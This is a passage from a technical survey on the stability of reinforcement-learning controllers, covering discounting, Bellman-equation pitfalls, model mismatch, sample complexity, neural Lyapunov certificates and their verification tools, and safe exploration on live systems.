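γ²PBR⁻¹BᵀP + Q − (1 − γ)P must be positive definite.

In the one-number example, this gives exactly 1/3. The paper also states that the policy is stable if and only if γJ plus some quadratic term is a Lyapunov function. The added term may be negative in some directions, which earlier constructions did not allow.

Their two-variable example shows that raising γ does not always help. The optimal policy is stable for γ below 0.02, unstable from 0.02 to 0.12, and stable again above 0.12. The system is stable without any control, because its eigenvalues are 0.97 and −0.97. With a very small γ, the agent barely acts, so the system stays stable. With a slightly larger γ, it acts to reduce costs in the next few steps, and this destabilises the system. The weaker condition guarantees stability only from γ = 0.30 upwards, and another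 test from the literature guarantees it only from 0.97.

For nonlinear systems, de Brusse, Granzotto and colleagues (2024), in *Policy iteration for discrete-time systems with discounted costs*, use a similar argument. Suppose each step costs at least the squared distance from the target, and the optimal total cost is at most B times that squared distance. Their condition then guarantees asymptotic stability for

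γ > 1 − 1/B.

B measures how hard the system is to bring back. In the one-number example B is 4.24, so the guarantee starts at γ = 0.76, which is safe but far above the true threshold. The theorem also assumes that an optimal policy exists and that the system has no random disturbances.

The same paper gives a reason to discount. *Policy iteration* repeatedly computes the cost of the current policy and then improves the policy. Without discounting, it must start from a stable policy, because an unstable one has an infinite cost. With discounting, it can start from a mildly unstable policy. At γ = 0.8, for example, the unstable policy a = −0.9s has a finite cost of about 57s², and one improvement step changes it to a = −1.96s, which is stable. The paper proves that the policies become stabilising after a finite number of steps, which can be computed in advance.

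Random systems have weaker guarantees. Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues (2025) prove *recurrence* in *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*. This means roughly that the state keeps returning to a neighbourhood of the target, though it may leave between visits. Moving the discount factor γ closer to 1 can shrink this neighbourhood or enlarge the set of permitted initial states.

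### Does a high reward imply stability?

These results concern the optimal policy. In practice, an engineer usually has a trained policy with a high reward and wants to conclude that it is stable.

In the example at γ = 0.3, the unstable optimal policy has a discounted cost of 2.84 from s = 1. The policy a = −1.1s, which shrinks the error by 10% a step, has a higher discounted cost of 2.92, so anyone ranking the two by discounted reward would choose the unstable one.

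Removing the discount from the evaluation fixes this quickly. Over three steps, the undiscounted cost is about 6.5 for the unstable policy and 5.5 for the stable one, and the gap keeps growing. If the cost of each step is at least the squared distance from the target, and the undiscounted sum over all time is finite, the distance must go to zero. But a real test has finitely many steps, so it can still miss slow growth.

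A sharper test compares two numbers at each state. For any fixed policy on a system without noise, the policy's own discounted cost J falls from one step to the next exactly when

J(s) < c(s)/(1 − γ).

The right-hand side is the total discounted cost if the current cost continued forever. At γ = 0.99, J must stay below 100 times the current cost. If the inequality holds at every state except the target in a region the system cannot leave, and J meets the usual conditions on its shape, then J is a Lyapunov function in that region. The average reward over test runs cannot establish this, because it combines states where the inequality holds with states where it fails. A failure at some state does not prove instability, since J may rise for one step but fall over several, and some computer-checked certificates make use of this.

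Many practical rewards are unsuitable for the test. For example, a reward that penalises a robot only for falling has c(s) = 0 in every upright state, so the inequality never holds there.

Choosing a stable policy may sacrifice very little reward. In the two-variable example, de Brusse and colleagues looked for a stabilising policy as close as possible to the unstable optimal one. From the starting state they tested, its discounted cost was less than 0.1% above the optimum for every γ. A second design method, which minimised an upper bound on the cost, gave costs up to 30% above the optimum. Zanon and colleagues restrict the search to stabilising policies from the start, so the agent finds the optimal policy if it is stable and the best stable one otherwise. Their simplest guarantee assumes that the controller's model of the system is exact.

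### False solutions of the Bellman equation

Many algorithms adjust a neural network until it satisfies the Bellman equation and then derive a policy from the network, without computing the total cost directly. If the number of states is finite and γ is below 1, the true optimal cost is the equation's only solution, but with continuous states there can be others.

In the one-number example with γ = 1, the equation for P reduces to P² − 4P − 1 = 0, which has a second root, P = 2 − √5 ≈ −0.24. With this P, the function Ps² satisfies the Bellman equation exactly, but the resulting policy, a = +0.62s, pushes the state away from the target and multiplies the error by 2.62 at each step.

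*Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (You, Molu and Abraham, 2025) counts the solutions to the Bellman equation for a linear system. A system with n state variables has an associated matrix with 2n eigenvalues, which come in pairs, λ and 1/λ. Each choice of n eigenvalues gives a solution, and the chosen eigenvalues are the growth factors of the resulting closed loop. Only one choice takes all n from inside the unit circle, so only one solution stabilises the system. The number of choices is 2 for one variable, 924 for six and 184,756 for ten. The result assumes that the actions can influence every part of the state and that the cost reflects all of it.

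With discounting, even that one solution may fail to stabilise the system. In the one-number example, the growth factors of the two solutions multiply to 1/γ, which is greater than 1, so at most one factor can be below 1. When γ is below 1/3, neither is. You et al. prove more generally that at most one solution stabilises a linear system in continuous time.

They also show that a small Bellman error does not guarantee stability, because training can find a false solution. They trained a network on 10,000 states of a two-variable linear system until its mean squared error in the Bellman equation fell below 0.0001, but it had converged to an unstable solution, and the policy made the state diverge. Which solution the network reached depended heavily on its initial weights.

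The proposed remedy is a network whose output is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, whatever its weights. This rules out functions such as −0.24s². In simulations of a cart with a pole and of a drone, both the ordinary network and the new one reduced the Bellman error, but only the new one led to stable policies. The supporting theorem assumes no discounting and a fixed target, so it does not cover a walking robot that has to settle into a cycle. Methods that optimise the policy directly avoid the false solutions but still have the problem with the discount factor γ.

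### When the model is wrong

An agent usually learns in a simulator or from a fitted model, then acts on a different system. *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues, 2026) examines how different the two may be. It measures the mismatch as the largest gap between the real and the predicted next state, divided by the combined size of the state and the action. The model must therefore be exact at the target, but its error may grow further away.

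Their theorem guarantees that the real state converges to the target exponentially fast if three terms add up to less than 1:

- a term that grows with the mismatch;
- B(1 − γ), the price of discounting, where B again bounds the optimal cost;
- B²e^(−N/B), the price of planning only N steps ahead.

The last term disappears if the agent plans over an infinite horizon, and if the model is also perfect, the condition returns to γ > 1 − 1/B. The theorem assumes a quadratic cost that penalises every state and action, and a model whose predictions change smoothly enough with the state. The system must also start in a region where the bound on the mismatch holds. If the model is wrong at the target itself, the state can at best settle near it.

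Earlier bounds weakened as the planning horizon grew and failed for an infinite one. The new bound avoids this because a stable system damps the errors that a wrong model introduces, so they do not accumulate.

Discounting makes the agent use smaller corrections, which leaves less margin if the system is more unstable than expected. In the one-number example, suppose the agent finds the optimal policy for s' = 2s + a but the true coefficient of s is larger than 2. With γ = 1, the policy keeps the system stable up to a coefficient of 2.62. This limit falls to 2.58 for γ = 0.9, 2.28 for γ = 0.5 and 2.04 for γ = 0.35.

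Moldenhauer and colleagues found the opposite for a simulated inverted pendulum. Their theorem allows a larger mismatch with γ = 0.95 than with γ = 1. The discounting term uses up 0.48 of the available 1, but discounting also shrinks the effect of errors far in the future, which more than compensates. Because both guarantees are conservative, comparing them does not show that the pendulum itself withstands more model error under the discounted policy.

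The mismatch in the pendulum example was also small, about 0.0000015, which is the difference between an exact solution of the equations and a good numerical approximation. With γ = 1, the theorem covers this mismatch for every horizon of at least 45 steps. The gap between a simulator and a physical robot, with its friction, worn gears and delays, is far larger. The authors expect that they can tighten their bounds.

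### What finite data can prove

Han and colleagues propose a stability test that needs no model. An engineer records M runs of T steps each and averages the quantity

L(s') − L(s) + α₃c(s)

over all the steps. L is a candidate Lyapunov function, c(s) is the squared distance from the target, capped at a maximum C, and α₃ is a positive constant. If the average is −ε or lower and the runs are long enough, the theorem states that the system is mean-square stable with at least a certain probability. That probability approaches 1 as the number and length of the runs grow.

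The theorem assumes that, under the policy, the states settle fast enough into a single long-run distribution. It also assumes that the starting states cover a whole neighbourhood of the target, and that L lies between two multiples of c, the larger of which is α₂c.

Unfortunately, the two conditions on the data contradict each other. Along one run, the changes in L add up to its final value minus its initial value. Since L is never negative and never exceeds α₂C, the total drop is at most α₂C and the average drop per step at most α₂C/T. So ε cannot be larger than α₂C/T. The condition on the length of the runs amounts to

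ε ≥ (α₂ + α₃)C · T^β / T,

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how slowly the states settle. The right-hand side is always larger than α₂C/T. No set of recorded runs can meet both conditions, so the theorem as stated cannot certify any system.

The paper's experiment does not depend on the theorem. Han and colleagues trained two policies to balance a simulated pole on a cart and bring the cart to a set position. One came from REINFORCE, an algorithm that minimises the total cost, and the other from a variant that adds a learned Lyapunov function to the objective. The variant's policy stabilised the system from the starting positions shown, but under the REINFORCE policy the pole kept oscillating and the cart did not settle. This is useful evidence that the choice of objective matters, but it comes from one simulated task.

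Another way to get a guarantee from data is to fit a model first. Moldenhauer and colleagues cite methods that make the model's mismatch with the real system arbitrarily small on a bounded region, given enough data from that region and some smoothness in the system. Their own theorem then applies to the policy computed from that model. The difficulty is how much data this requires.

### How much data stabilisation requires

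Even for some linear systems, every algorithm needs an enormous amount of data to learn a stabilising policy. *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (2022) studies a learner that may explore in any way, provided the average energy of its actions stays within a limit, and must then output a linear policy that stabilises the system. A class of systems counts as easy if the required number of samples and the energy grow only polynomially with the number of state variables n.

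*On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (2023) studies classes of linear systems for which the number of samples needed to learn to stabilise the system grows exponentially with its dimension n, whatever the algorithm. It attributes an earlier result of this kind to the difficulty of identifying the system.

The number of samples needed to learn a stabilising policy can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Suppose an action's effect passes through n variables in a row and halves at each link. The last variable is unstable and is the only one with noise. The learner does not know whether the action pushes this variable up or down, and a policy that stabilises it in one case fails in the other. The effect on the last variable is only about 2^(−n), so detecting its direction through the noise takes roughly 4^n samples, which is about a million for ten variables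 and a trillion for twenty.

Many systems are much easier to stabilise. According to *Stabilizing Linear Systems under Partial Observability* (2025), the standard approach of identifying the whole system and then designing a policy needs at least on the order of n samples for a system with n state dimensions. Even this can be too many if the learner has only one continuous run, because an unstable system moves away from the target while the learner collects data. In the example s' = 2s + a, twenty steps without effective control multiply the error by about a million.

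*On the Sample Complexity of Stabilizing LTI Systems on a Single Trajectory* (Hu, Wierman and Qu, 2022) reduces the number of samples needed by learning only the unstable part of the system. Its algorithm needs roughly k samples, up to logarithmic factors, where k is the number of unstable directions. This is a large reduction for a machine with 100 state variables and two unstable directions. The result is consistent with the exponential lower bounds because its assumptions exclude the hardest systems. The state still grows during the first k or so steps, which is why algorithms that learn on a live system usually start from a policy that already stabilises it.

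## Computer-checked certificates for trained policies

A Lyapunov function proves that a closed loop is stable, but for most nonlinear systems nobody knows how to write one. Researchers therefore train a neural network to act as the function and check it with a separate program. If the program proves that the network meets Lyapunov's conditions everywhere in a stated region, the network and the proof form a *certificate*. A certificate covers infinitely many starting states, which test runs cannot do, but it requires equations for both the policy and the system it controls.

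Most of this work treats time as continuous, so the closed loop is ẋ = f(x), where x is the state and f gives its rate of change. The function V must still be zero at the target and positive elsewhere. The third condition is now that V's rate of change along the motion, ∇V(x)·f(x), must be negative everywhere except at the target. Here ∇V lists the slopes of V in each direction.

### The learner and the verifier

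Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, use a typical version of the training loop:

1. The learner draws sample states from the region and trains a network V on them. The training loss penalises V for being nonzero at the target, for being negative at a sampled state, and for rising along the motion.
2. The verifier searches the whole region, including the gaps between samples, for a state where V breaks a condition.
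3. If it finds such a state, called a *counterexample*, the learner adds it to the training data and trains again.
4. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no counterexample exists.

The loop is not guaranteed to end, because the network may be too small to represent a Lyapunov function, or the policy may be unstable and have none.

Some conditions are easier to build into the network than to learn. Hyperlyve, the paper's software, subtracts V's value at the target from the network's output after each round, so V(0) is always zero. It also moves each counterexample to the nearby state with the worst violation before adding it to the data, because the network learns little from a state that barely breaks a condition.

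The loop can certify a finished policy or train the policy and the certificate together. Joint training is easier because the policy can change wherever the certificate fails. An engineer who wants to keep an existing reinforcement-learning policy has to certify it unchanged.

### Three ways to search a whole region

For example, the one-variable closed loop ẋ = −x + x³ has the interval between −1 and 1 as its region of attraction, because there the linear term, which drives x towards zero, outweighs the cubic term. If the candidate Lyapunov function is V = |x|, then for positive x it changes at the rate x³ − x, and the verifier has to prove that this rate is negative for every x from, say, 0.1 to 0.9.

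A *logic solver* searches for a counterexample. To check that x³ − x is negative for every x between 0.1 and 0.9, it looks for an x in that interval where x³ − x is at least 0. If it proves that none exists, the condition holds throughout the interval. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) explain in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* that no algorithm can settle such questions in general over an unlimited space once the formula contains sines or similar functions. The equations for robot arms and many neural networks contain these functions, so solvers such as dReal work on a bounded region. They can take hours on systems with only two variables.

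*Bound propagation* computes a guaranteed upper limit for the rate over a whole interval. Between 0.1 and 0.9, −x is at most −0.1 and x³ is at most 0.729, so the rate is at most 0.629. This limit is true but useless, because it is above zero. The verifier therefore splits the interval and tries again on each part, a procedure known as *branch and bound*. Five pieces are enough here:

| Piece | Upper limit on x³ − x |
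|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.3 | −0.073 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | −0.175 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | −0.157 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | −0.188 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | −0.071 |

The leading tool of this kind, α,β-CROWN, computes tighter bounds by passing linear functions of the input, rather than fixed numbers, through the layers of a network. It processes many pieces of the input region at once on a graphics processor, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

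The third approach uses the structure of a *ReLU network*, whose neurons each output either zero or their input unchanged. Such a network divides its input space into flat-sided regions and is linear on each one. For example, |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) is a ReLU network with two neurons and two regions that meet at zero. A linear function on a flat-sided region is lowest at a corner, so the verifier can check that V is positive by evaluating it at the corners. The slopes of V are also constant within each region, so the verifier only has to bound the dynamics f, while other tools have to bound V and f together. Hyperlyve lists all the regions and checks them in parallel.

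### Training for a larger region of attraction

A certificate that covers only a tiny region has little use. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) attribute the small regions of earlier methods to the choice of training states. Those methods usually draw states from a box fixed in advance. A small box limits the region that can be certified, but if the box is large, nearly every random state lies outside the region of attraction. For a cart with a pole, the region Li, Zhong and colleagues eventually found filled less than 1% of the box.

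Their method relies on a theorem by the mathematician Vladimir Zubov, which describes a function W that marks the exact edge of the region of attraction. One version is

W(x) = tanh(a ∫ |x(t)|^p dt),

where the integral adds up the distance from the target along the whole trajectory that starts at x, and a and p are positive constants. If the trajectory converges fast enough, the integral is finite and W is below 1. If it never converges, the integral is infinite and W equals 1. For ẋ = −x + x³ with a = 1 and p = 2, the formula gives W = x²/(2 − x²), which is 0 at the target and reaches 1 exactly at x = −1 and x = 1.

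In the first stage, Li and colleagues train a policy and an approximation of W together. They choose half of the training states from inside the current estimate of the region and half from where W is close to 1, so the network learns about both sides of the region's edge. They periodically simulate trajectories from inside the estimate and enlarge the box to contain every state on the trajectories that converge. Computing the full integral would require long simulations, so they simulate for as little as 0.01 seconds and use the network's own estimate for the rest, much as reinforcement learning estimates a state's value from the value of the next state.

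The second stage searches for counterexamples and retrains on them. Both stages were necessary. On the cart with a pole, the first stage alone produced a policy that converged in every sampled run but failed formal verification every time. Searching for counterexamples without the first stage produced nothing that worked.

Li and colleagues report regions of attraction 5 to 150,000 times larger than those of earlier methods, but their results table shows gains of only about 2.3 and 2.9 times over the best earlier method on two of the two-variable systems. The 150,000 figure comes from a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. Volume exaggerates the gain in high dimensions, since a region 7.3 times wider in each of six directions has about 150,000 times the volume. That increase in width is still a large improvement for a drone recovering from a gust.

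The evidence weakens as the number of variables grows:

| Systems | State variables | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, path following and others | 2 | Formal proof |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | Formal proof, about 21 hours of computing |
| Planar drone | 6 | No counterexample found; formal proof that one set is never left, about 58 hours |
| Two other aircraft models | 6 | No counterexample found |
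| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | Sampled trajectories only |

Even the formal result for the planar drone proves only that the set is forward invariant, not that trajectories in it approach the target.

For the twelve-variable drone, more than a million simulated trajectories from the estimated region all converged. If the starting states were independent and uniformly spread, this means with 95% confidence that fewer than about three in a million states in the region fail to converge. But a longer search often still found states where the Lyapunov condition did not hold. Such a state does not necessarily lead to a crash, since W can rise briefly on the way to the target, but it does mean that the function is not a certificate.

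### Hyperlyve's running times

Yarbrough and colleagues tested Hyperlyve on systems from several fields. Some had a neural network controller, and others had no controller. The table gives the time for the whole loop of training and checking, then the time two tools needed to check the finished function. Each check had a one-hour limit.

| System | State variables | Neural controller | Whole loop | Final check, Hyperlyve | Final check, α,β-CROWN |
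|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | yes | 11 s | 6.5 s | 15 s |
| Lorenz system, a simple weather model | 3 | no | 43 s | 12 s | 33 s |
| Two-joint robot arm | 4 | yes | 3,194 s | 143 s | over 1 hour |
| Epidemic in ten linked groups | 10 | no | 77 s | about 3 s | over 1 hour |

The ten-variable result is weak evidence about trained policies, because its model describes how an infection spreads and dies out among ten groups and has no controller. The hardest case with a neural controller was the robot arm, which took about 53 minutes even though its state has only four variables, two joint angles and two speeds. The arm's equations contain products of speeds and sines of angles, and the verifier has to bound these together with a controller of four layers of 64 neurons. The number of variables alone is therefore a poor guide to difficulty.

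The arm's controller also came from a method other than reinforcement learning, one that trains a controller together with a different kind of stability certificate. The certified box is small, allowing each angle to differ from the target by at most 22.5 degrees.

Most of those 53 minutes went into training and checking candidates that failed. Other tools take especially long to check candidates that are almost right. Late in the arm's training, one candidate had a violation in a single region. Hyperlyve found it in 13 seconds and α,β-CROWN in 53 minutes, while a third tool, Vibecheck, did not find it within an hour. These comparisons use functions that Hyperlyve's own loop produced, in the ReLU form that suits it. On the Lorenz system, Vibecheck was slightly faster than Hyperlyve.

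### Why no verifier is always fast

Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking whether a ReLU network is a Lyapunov function is *co-NP-complete*. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here, that proof is a single state where a Lyapunov condition fails. Co-NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve all of them in time that grows only polynomially with problem size.

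The result covers two tasks. Checking that V is positive is easy once the corners of all the regions are known, but listing the regions is hard because their number can grow exponentially. Checking that V falls is hard even within one region. The proof uses an older theorem showing that, even for a quadratic function, it is hard to decide whether the function rises above zero anywhere in a flat-sided region. A robot's dynamics are usually more complicated than a quadratic.

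Faster computers and better tools cannot remove this worst case, but they can still work well on the systems that engineers care about. A function can also be much easier to verify if it is trained for that purpose, for instance by keeping the network small. The arm's certificate has only 42 neurons, and the pendulum's has 16.

### Functions that may rise for a few steps

A policy from reinforcement learning comes with a natural candidate for a certificate, its value function. With discounting, however, this function can rise along a trajectory even when the policy is stable. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, therefore relax the requirement that V fall at every step. Working in discrete time, they require only that a weighted average of its next M values be below its present value:

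(1/M) · [σ₁V(x₁) + … + σ_M V(x_M)] < V(x₀).

Here x₁ to x_M are the next M states, and the weights σ are at least 0 and average at least 1. If all of the next M values were at least V(x₀), the left side would also be at least V(x₀), so at least one of them must be lower. The same argument applies from that state, which gives a sequence of ever lower values at most M steps apart. With the usual smoothness assumptions, this proves asymptotic stability.

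In the two-variable system from the first section, x' = 0.5x + 10y and y' = 0.5y, the function x² + y² failed Lyapunov's ordinary test because it can rise sharply at first. After eight steps, though, it has fallen to at most 40% of its starting value, whatever the starting state, so it passes the relaxed test with M = 8 and all the weight on the last step.

To certify an existing policy, Long and colleagues take the value function J learned during training and add a correction from a new neural network. They shift both parts to be zero at the target and add a small multiple of the squared distance to keep the sum positive elsewhere. A second network chooses the weights for each state. They train both networks on simulated runs of M steps and penalise every violation of the inequality. In the linear-quadratic case, where exact answers are available, the relaxed test proves stability for a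 wider range of discount factors than the ordinary test.

They applied this to two standard benchmarks. In one, a motor must swing a pendulum upright but is too weak to lift it directly, so it has to swing the pendulum back and forth first. Three policies, trained with the algorithms PPO, SAC and TD-MPC, passed at all 10,000 test states with M = 15. In the other, a cart must swing up a pole, and policies from SAC and TD-MPC passed at all 1,000,000 test states with M = 20. The PPO policy for the cart failed to stabilise the pole from some starting states, so the paper lists no certificate for it.

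The paper's title and abstract refer to certifying these policies, but the evidence comes from testing a large sample of states. Passing at 10,000 random states shows with 95% confidence that the inequality fails on less than 0.03% of the state space. It cannot rule out a small region where the inequality fails. According to the paper, formally verifying a trained policy along with its learned weights is still too demanding for existing tools.

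Their formal proofs cover policies that they trained jointly with the certificate, using fixed weights. α,β-CROWN verified these policies for a pendulum, a path-following vehicle and a planar drone with six state variables. Looking three steps ahead instead of one doubled the certified region for the pendulum but enlarged it by only 10% for the other two, and verification took longer because the tool had to bound several future states. The verified region is also not forward invariant, so a trajectory may leave it for a step or two before returning and could hit a wall just outside.

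Discrete time helps explain why this drone has a full certificate while the one Li and colleagues studied does not. The verifier compares values of V in discrete time, but in continuous time it has to bound the product of V's slopes and the dynamics. Li and colleagues identify loose bounds on such products as the main obstacle in higher dimensions.

### The 2026 verification competition

Developers of new tools usually choose their own test problems. An annual competition gives a more neutral comparison because its organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 30 sets of problems, one of which concerns Lyapunov stability.

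This set contains 80 problems about one planar drone with six state variables. The task in each problem is to determine whether the Lyapunov condition holds in a ring-shaped region where V lies between two given values. The time limit averaged less than half a minute per problem.

| Tool | Conditions proved | Counterexamples found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 68 | 12 | 0 |
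| NNV | 0 | 9 | 71 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 8 | 72 |

Proving that there are no counterexamples is much harder than finding one, because a proof has to cover every state in the ring, while a tool can find a counterexample by luck. Only two tools completed any of the proofs, and both completed all of them, so the test set is now too easy to separate the best tools.

It was also a favourable test. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the problems and trained the policy with a method designed to make verification easier. The whole network has 275 parameters, including a small ReLU network that replaces the drone's equations of flight with an approximation. Because the rings are random, proving 68 of them separately does not produce a single certificate for the drone.

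The competition also had 12 related problems on safety certificates, which aim to show that a system never leaves a permitted set. The problems had two to six state variables, and three tools solved all of them.

### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate is a theorem about the equations that model a machine. If the real motor is weaker than the modelled one, or the sensor reading arrives late, the theorem is still true but no longer describes the machine. Certificates therefore have the same sim-to-real gap as simulations. Hu and colleagues narrow it by fitting the equations to measured data and requiring the Lyapunov conditions to hold for every model consistent with the data. This works only if the engineer knows in advance which terms can appear in the equations. Changing the policy also voids the certificate, so an agent that keeps learning needs a new proof after each update.

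The certified region needs careful reading too. Suppose V falls everywhere in a box. A trajectory that starts in the box can still leave it, and outside the box nothing guarantees that V keeps falling. One of Hyperlyve's test systems shows how far this can go:

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂.

From the starting state (1, 10), on the edge of the certified box from −10 to 10, x₁ rises to about 810 before it comes back. The certificate for the box cannot show that x₁ will come back, but mathematicians have proved by other means that this system is stable from every starting state.

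By a theorem of Hu and colleagues, the certificate guarantees convergence from any set of the form V ≤ c that fits inside the box. This set can be much smaller than the box. Yarbrough and colleagues write that Hyperlyve typically certifies a larger volume than tools that compute a region of attraction, but they count the whole box, so the two volumes are not comparable. Li and colleagues address the problem by also checking that no trajectory leaves through the edge of the box.

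Most certificates also leave out a small neighbourhood of the target, because splitting would never finish there. In the example ẋ = −x + x³, on a piece from 0 to b, the upper limit on −x is 0 and the upper limit on x³ is b³, so the combined limit is positive however small b is. Hyperlyve leaves out everything within 0.000001 of the target, while the tools it was compared with leave out between 0.0001 and about 0.1. Long and colleagues leave out a ball partly because policies from reinforcement learning often settle near the target and not exactly on it.

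There are two ways to handle the hole around the target. Li and colleagues choose the hole so that any trajectory entering it provably stays there. The system then ends up close to the target, though it may keep moving. Hu and colleagues cover the hole with a separate proof. The closed loop is almost linear near the target, so they certify that region with a quadratic function and use the logic solver only for the rest.

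Finally, the software or its setup can be wrong. In the main track of the 2026 competition, 8 of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. α,β-CROWN gave one, while Vibecheck gave none, even though it was built in two months with an AI coding agent. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to support each claim that no counterexample exists with a proof that another program can check. Such a proof would not catch mistakes in the problem given to the tool. For example, Li and colleagues found that two earlier methods did not ensure that the policy holds the system still at the target, so the methods' guarantees of convergence were unsound.

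### From six variables to a humanoid

Among these results, the largest formal proofs for a neural policy cover drones with six state variables. The simulated Unitree G1 humanoid that Werner and colleagues studied has a state of 59 numbers at each footfall. Halving the range of each number once would produce 2⁵⁹ boxes, about 580,000 trillion, and a verifier that checked a million boxes per second would need 18,000 years to check them all.

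Real verifiers split only where their bounds are too loose, so this figure is not a forecast. The ten-variable epidemic model shows that some larger systems are easy to verify. A humanoid is unlikely to be, because it has many more joints than the two-joint arm, and they interact through the same kinds of terms that made the arm slow to verify.

Another obstacle besides size is that Hyperlyve assumes smooth dynamics and a single resting state as the target. A walking robot's speeds change abruptly when a foot strikes the ground, and its target is a cycle. A certificate for walking would have to use the Poincaré map, which usually has no exact formula for a robot with many joints.

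The compressed model that Werner and colleagues learned gives only an estimate. It still has 12 variables, twice as many as in the largest of these proofs, and at that size Li and colleagues had to use sampled trajectories.

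## Learning on a live system without losing stability

A stability certificate covers a fixed policy, but some agents keep learning on the machine itself because the simulator was inaccurate or the machine has changed since training. Every policy they try controls a real system, so the system has to stay stable throughout learning, not only at the end.

### Why exploration threatens stability

An agent has to vary its actions to find out what they do. Suppose it controls the system s' = gs + ba with the policy a = −1.5s, and does not know g and b. If it always follows this policy, it may see s halve at each step. That fits g = 2 and b = 1, but also g = 3.5 and b = 2, and even g = −1 and b = −1, where the action pushes the state the opposite way. More data from this policy cannot distinguish these cases.

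Adding a random number to each action gives the agent more varied data to learn from, but it also disturbs the system, so the error keeps fluctuating instead of going to zero. Control engineers call sufficiently varied input *persistent excitation*, and Vernade and colleagues point out that it can conflict with keeping a system steady. They consider it an open problem to explore stably, safely and efficiently at the same time.

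Standard algorithms do little to limit the disturbance. Many are *actor-critic* methods, which train two networks together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the long-run value of the actor's actions. Vernade and colleagues trained a simulated runner with one such method, soft actor-critic (SAC), and their agent took random actions for the first 100 steps to collect data. A simulator can restart after a fall, but the same 100 steps could damage a physical machine.

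Switching between two policies can destabilize a system even if each policy is stable on its own. Suppose one policy gives the closed loop x' = 0.5x + 10y, y' = 0.5y, and another gives x' = 0.5x, y' = 10x + 0.5y. Under either policy alone, every error eventually shrinks to zero. If the agent alternates between them at each step, the error grows about a hundredfold every two steps. Separate stability proofs for each policy are therefore not enough for an agent that updates often, but a single Lyapunov function that decreases under all of its policies is enough.

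### Exploring inside a region that is known to be safe

Safe model-based exploration, a method that dates from 2017, keeps the agent in a region from which it can return to the target with high probability. It works as follows:

1. The engineer supplies a first policy that stabilises the system near the target, and a candidate Lyapunov function V.
2. The agent fits a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, to its data. For every state and action the model gives a range of plausible next states, which is narrow near the data and wide far from them.
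3. The agent finds the largest region of the form V ≤ c in which V falls for every plausible next state.
4. It tries new actions only inside that region, and only if every plausible next state is also inside. Among these it prefers actions whose outcome is most uncertain.
5. It adds the results to its data, improves the policy and returns to step 2. As the ranges narrow, the region can grow.

The one-number system shows why the region grows. Suppose the motor limit is 1 and the agent knows only that g in s' = gs + a lies between 1.6 and 2.4. It applies a = −2s where the motor allows and full power elsewhere. In the worst case, g = 2.4, the motor can bring the state back only from within 1/1.4, or about 0.71, of the target.

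From s = 0.5, the agent may test any action between −1 and −0.49, since the next state then stays in the region for every plausible g. It tries −0.5 and measures a next state of 0.5, with an error of at most 0.05. So g must lie between 1.9 and 2.1, and the safe region extends to 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The true region of attraction ends at 1, and more precise data would bring the estimate closer to 1.

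The guarantee holds with high probability if the unknown part of the dynamics is as smooth as the Gaussian process assumes. In the original test, the agent optimised a neural network policy on a simulated inverted pendulum without the pendulum ever falling.

The method is hard to scale to systems with more state variables than a pendulum because it checks the condition on V over a grid of states. At 100 points per variable, the grid has 10,000 points for a pendulum, which has two variables, and 10²⁴ for a drone with twelve. Formal verification of finished networks has the same problem. The smoothness assumption also fails when a walking robot's foot strikes the ground, so the model's ranges could be too narrow there.

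*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that plans its exploration several steps ahead. The agent computes a range for the whole predicted trajectory and accepts a plan only if this range satisfies the safety constraints and ends in a set where safe actions are known to exist. If it later finds no acceptable new plan, it can finish the old one. Koller and colleagues used the method to explore the dynamics of an inverted pendulum and to learn a task on a cart with a pole. Their guarantee also holds with high probability, but it covers only the constraints, not convergence to a target.

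### Learning a Lyapunov function beside the policy

Other actor-critic methods train a network L to become a Lyapunov function while the policy is still learning, so they do not need one at the start. Training penalises L for breaking Lyapunov's conditions on recorded steps, and penalises the policy for actions after which L rises.

Early versions could use only data from the current policy, because L has to fall under that policy and not under an older one. Discarding old data is wasteful on a robot. *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning* solves this by making L depend on the action as well as the state. For a recorded step from s to s' under the action a, the change in L is

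L(s', π(s')) − L(s, a),

where π(s') is the action that the current policy would choose at s'. An old record therefore remains usable after the policy has changed. The policy pays a penalty of

β · max(0, rate of change of L + μ),

where μ is the slowest acceptable rate of fall and β sets the weight of the penalty. If L falls fast enough, the penalty is zero.

The paper adds this penalty to SAC and to PPO, another common algorithm. Over ten training runs of 100,000 steps on a simulated pendulum, the new version of SAC reached the highest reward of the five algorithms compared and in the fewest steps. In a sample run after training, it also held the pendulum closest to upright. On a simulated drone with 13 state variables, the new version of PPO followed a path more accurately than ordinary PPO. An earlier Lyapunov method, POLYC, reached a similar reward there but needed more training.

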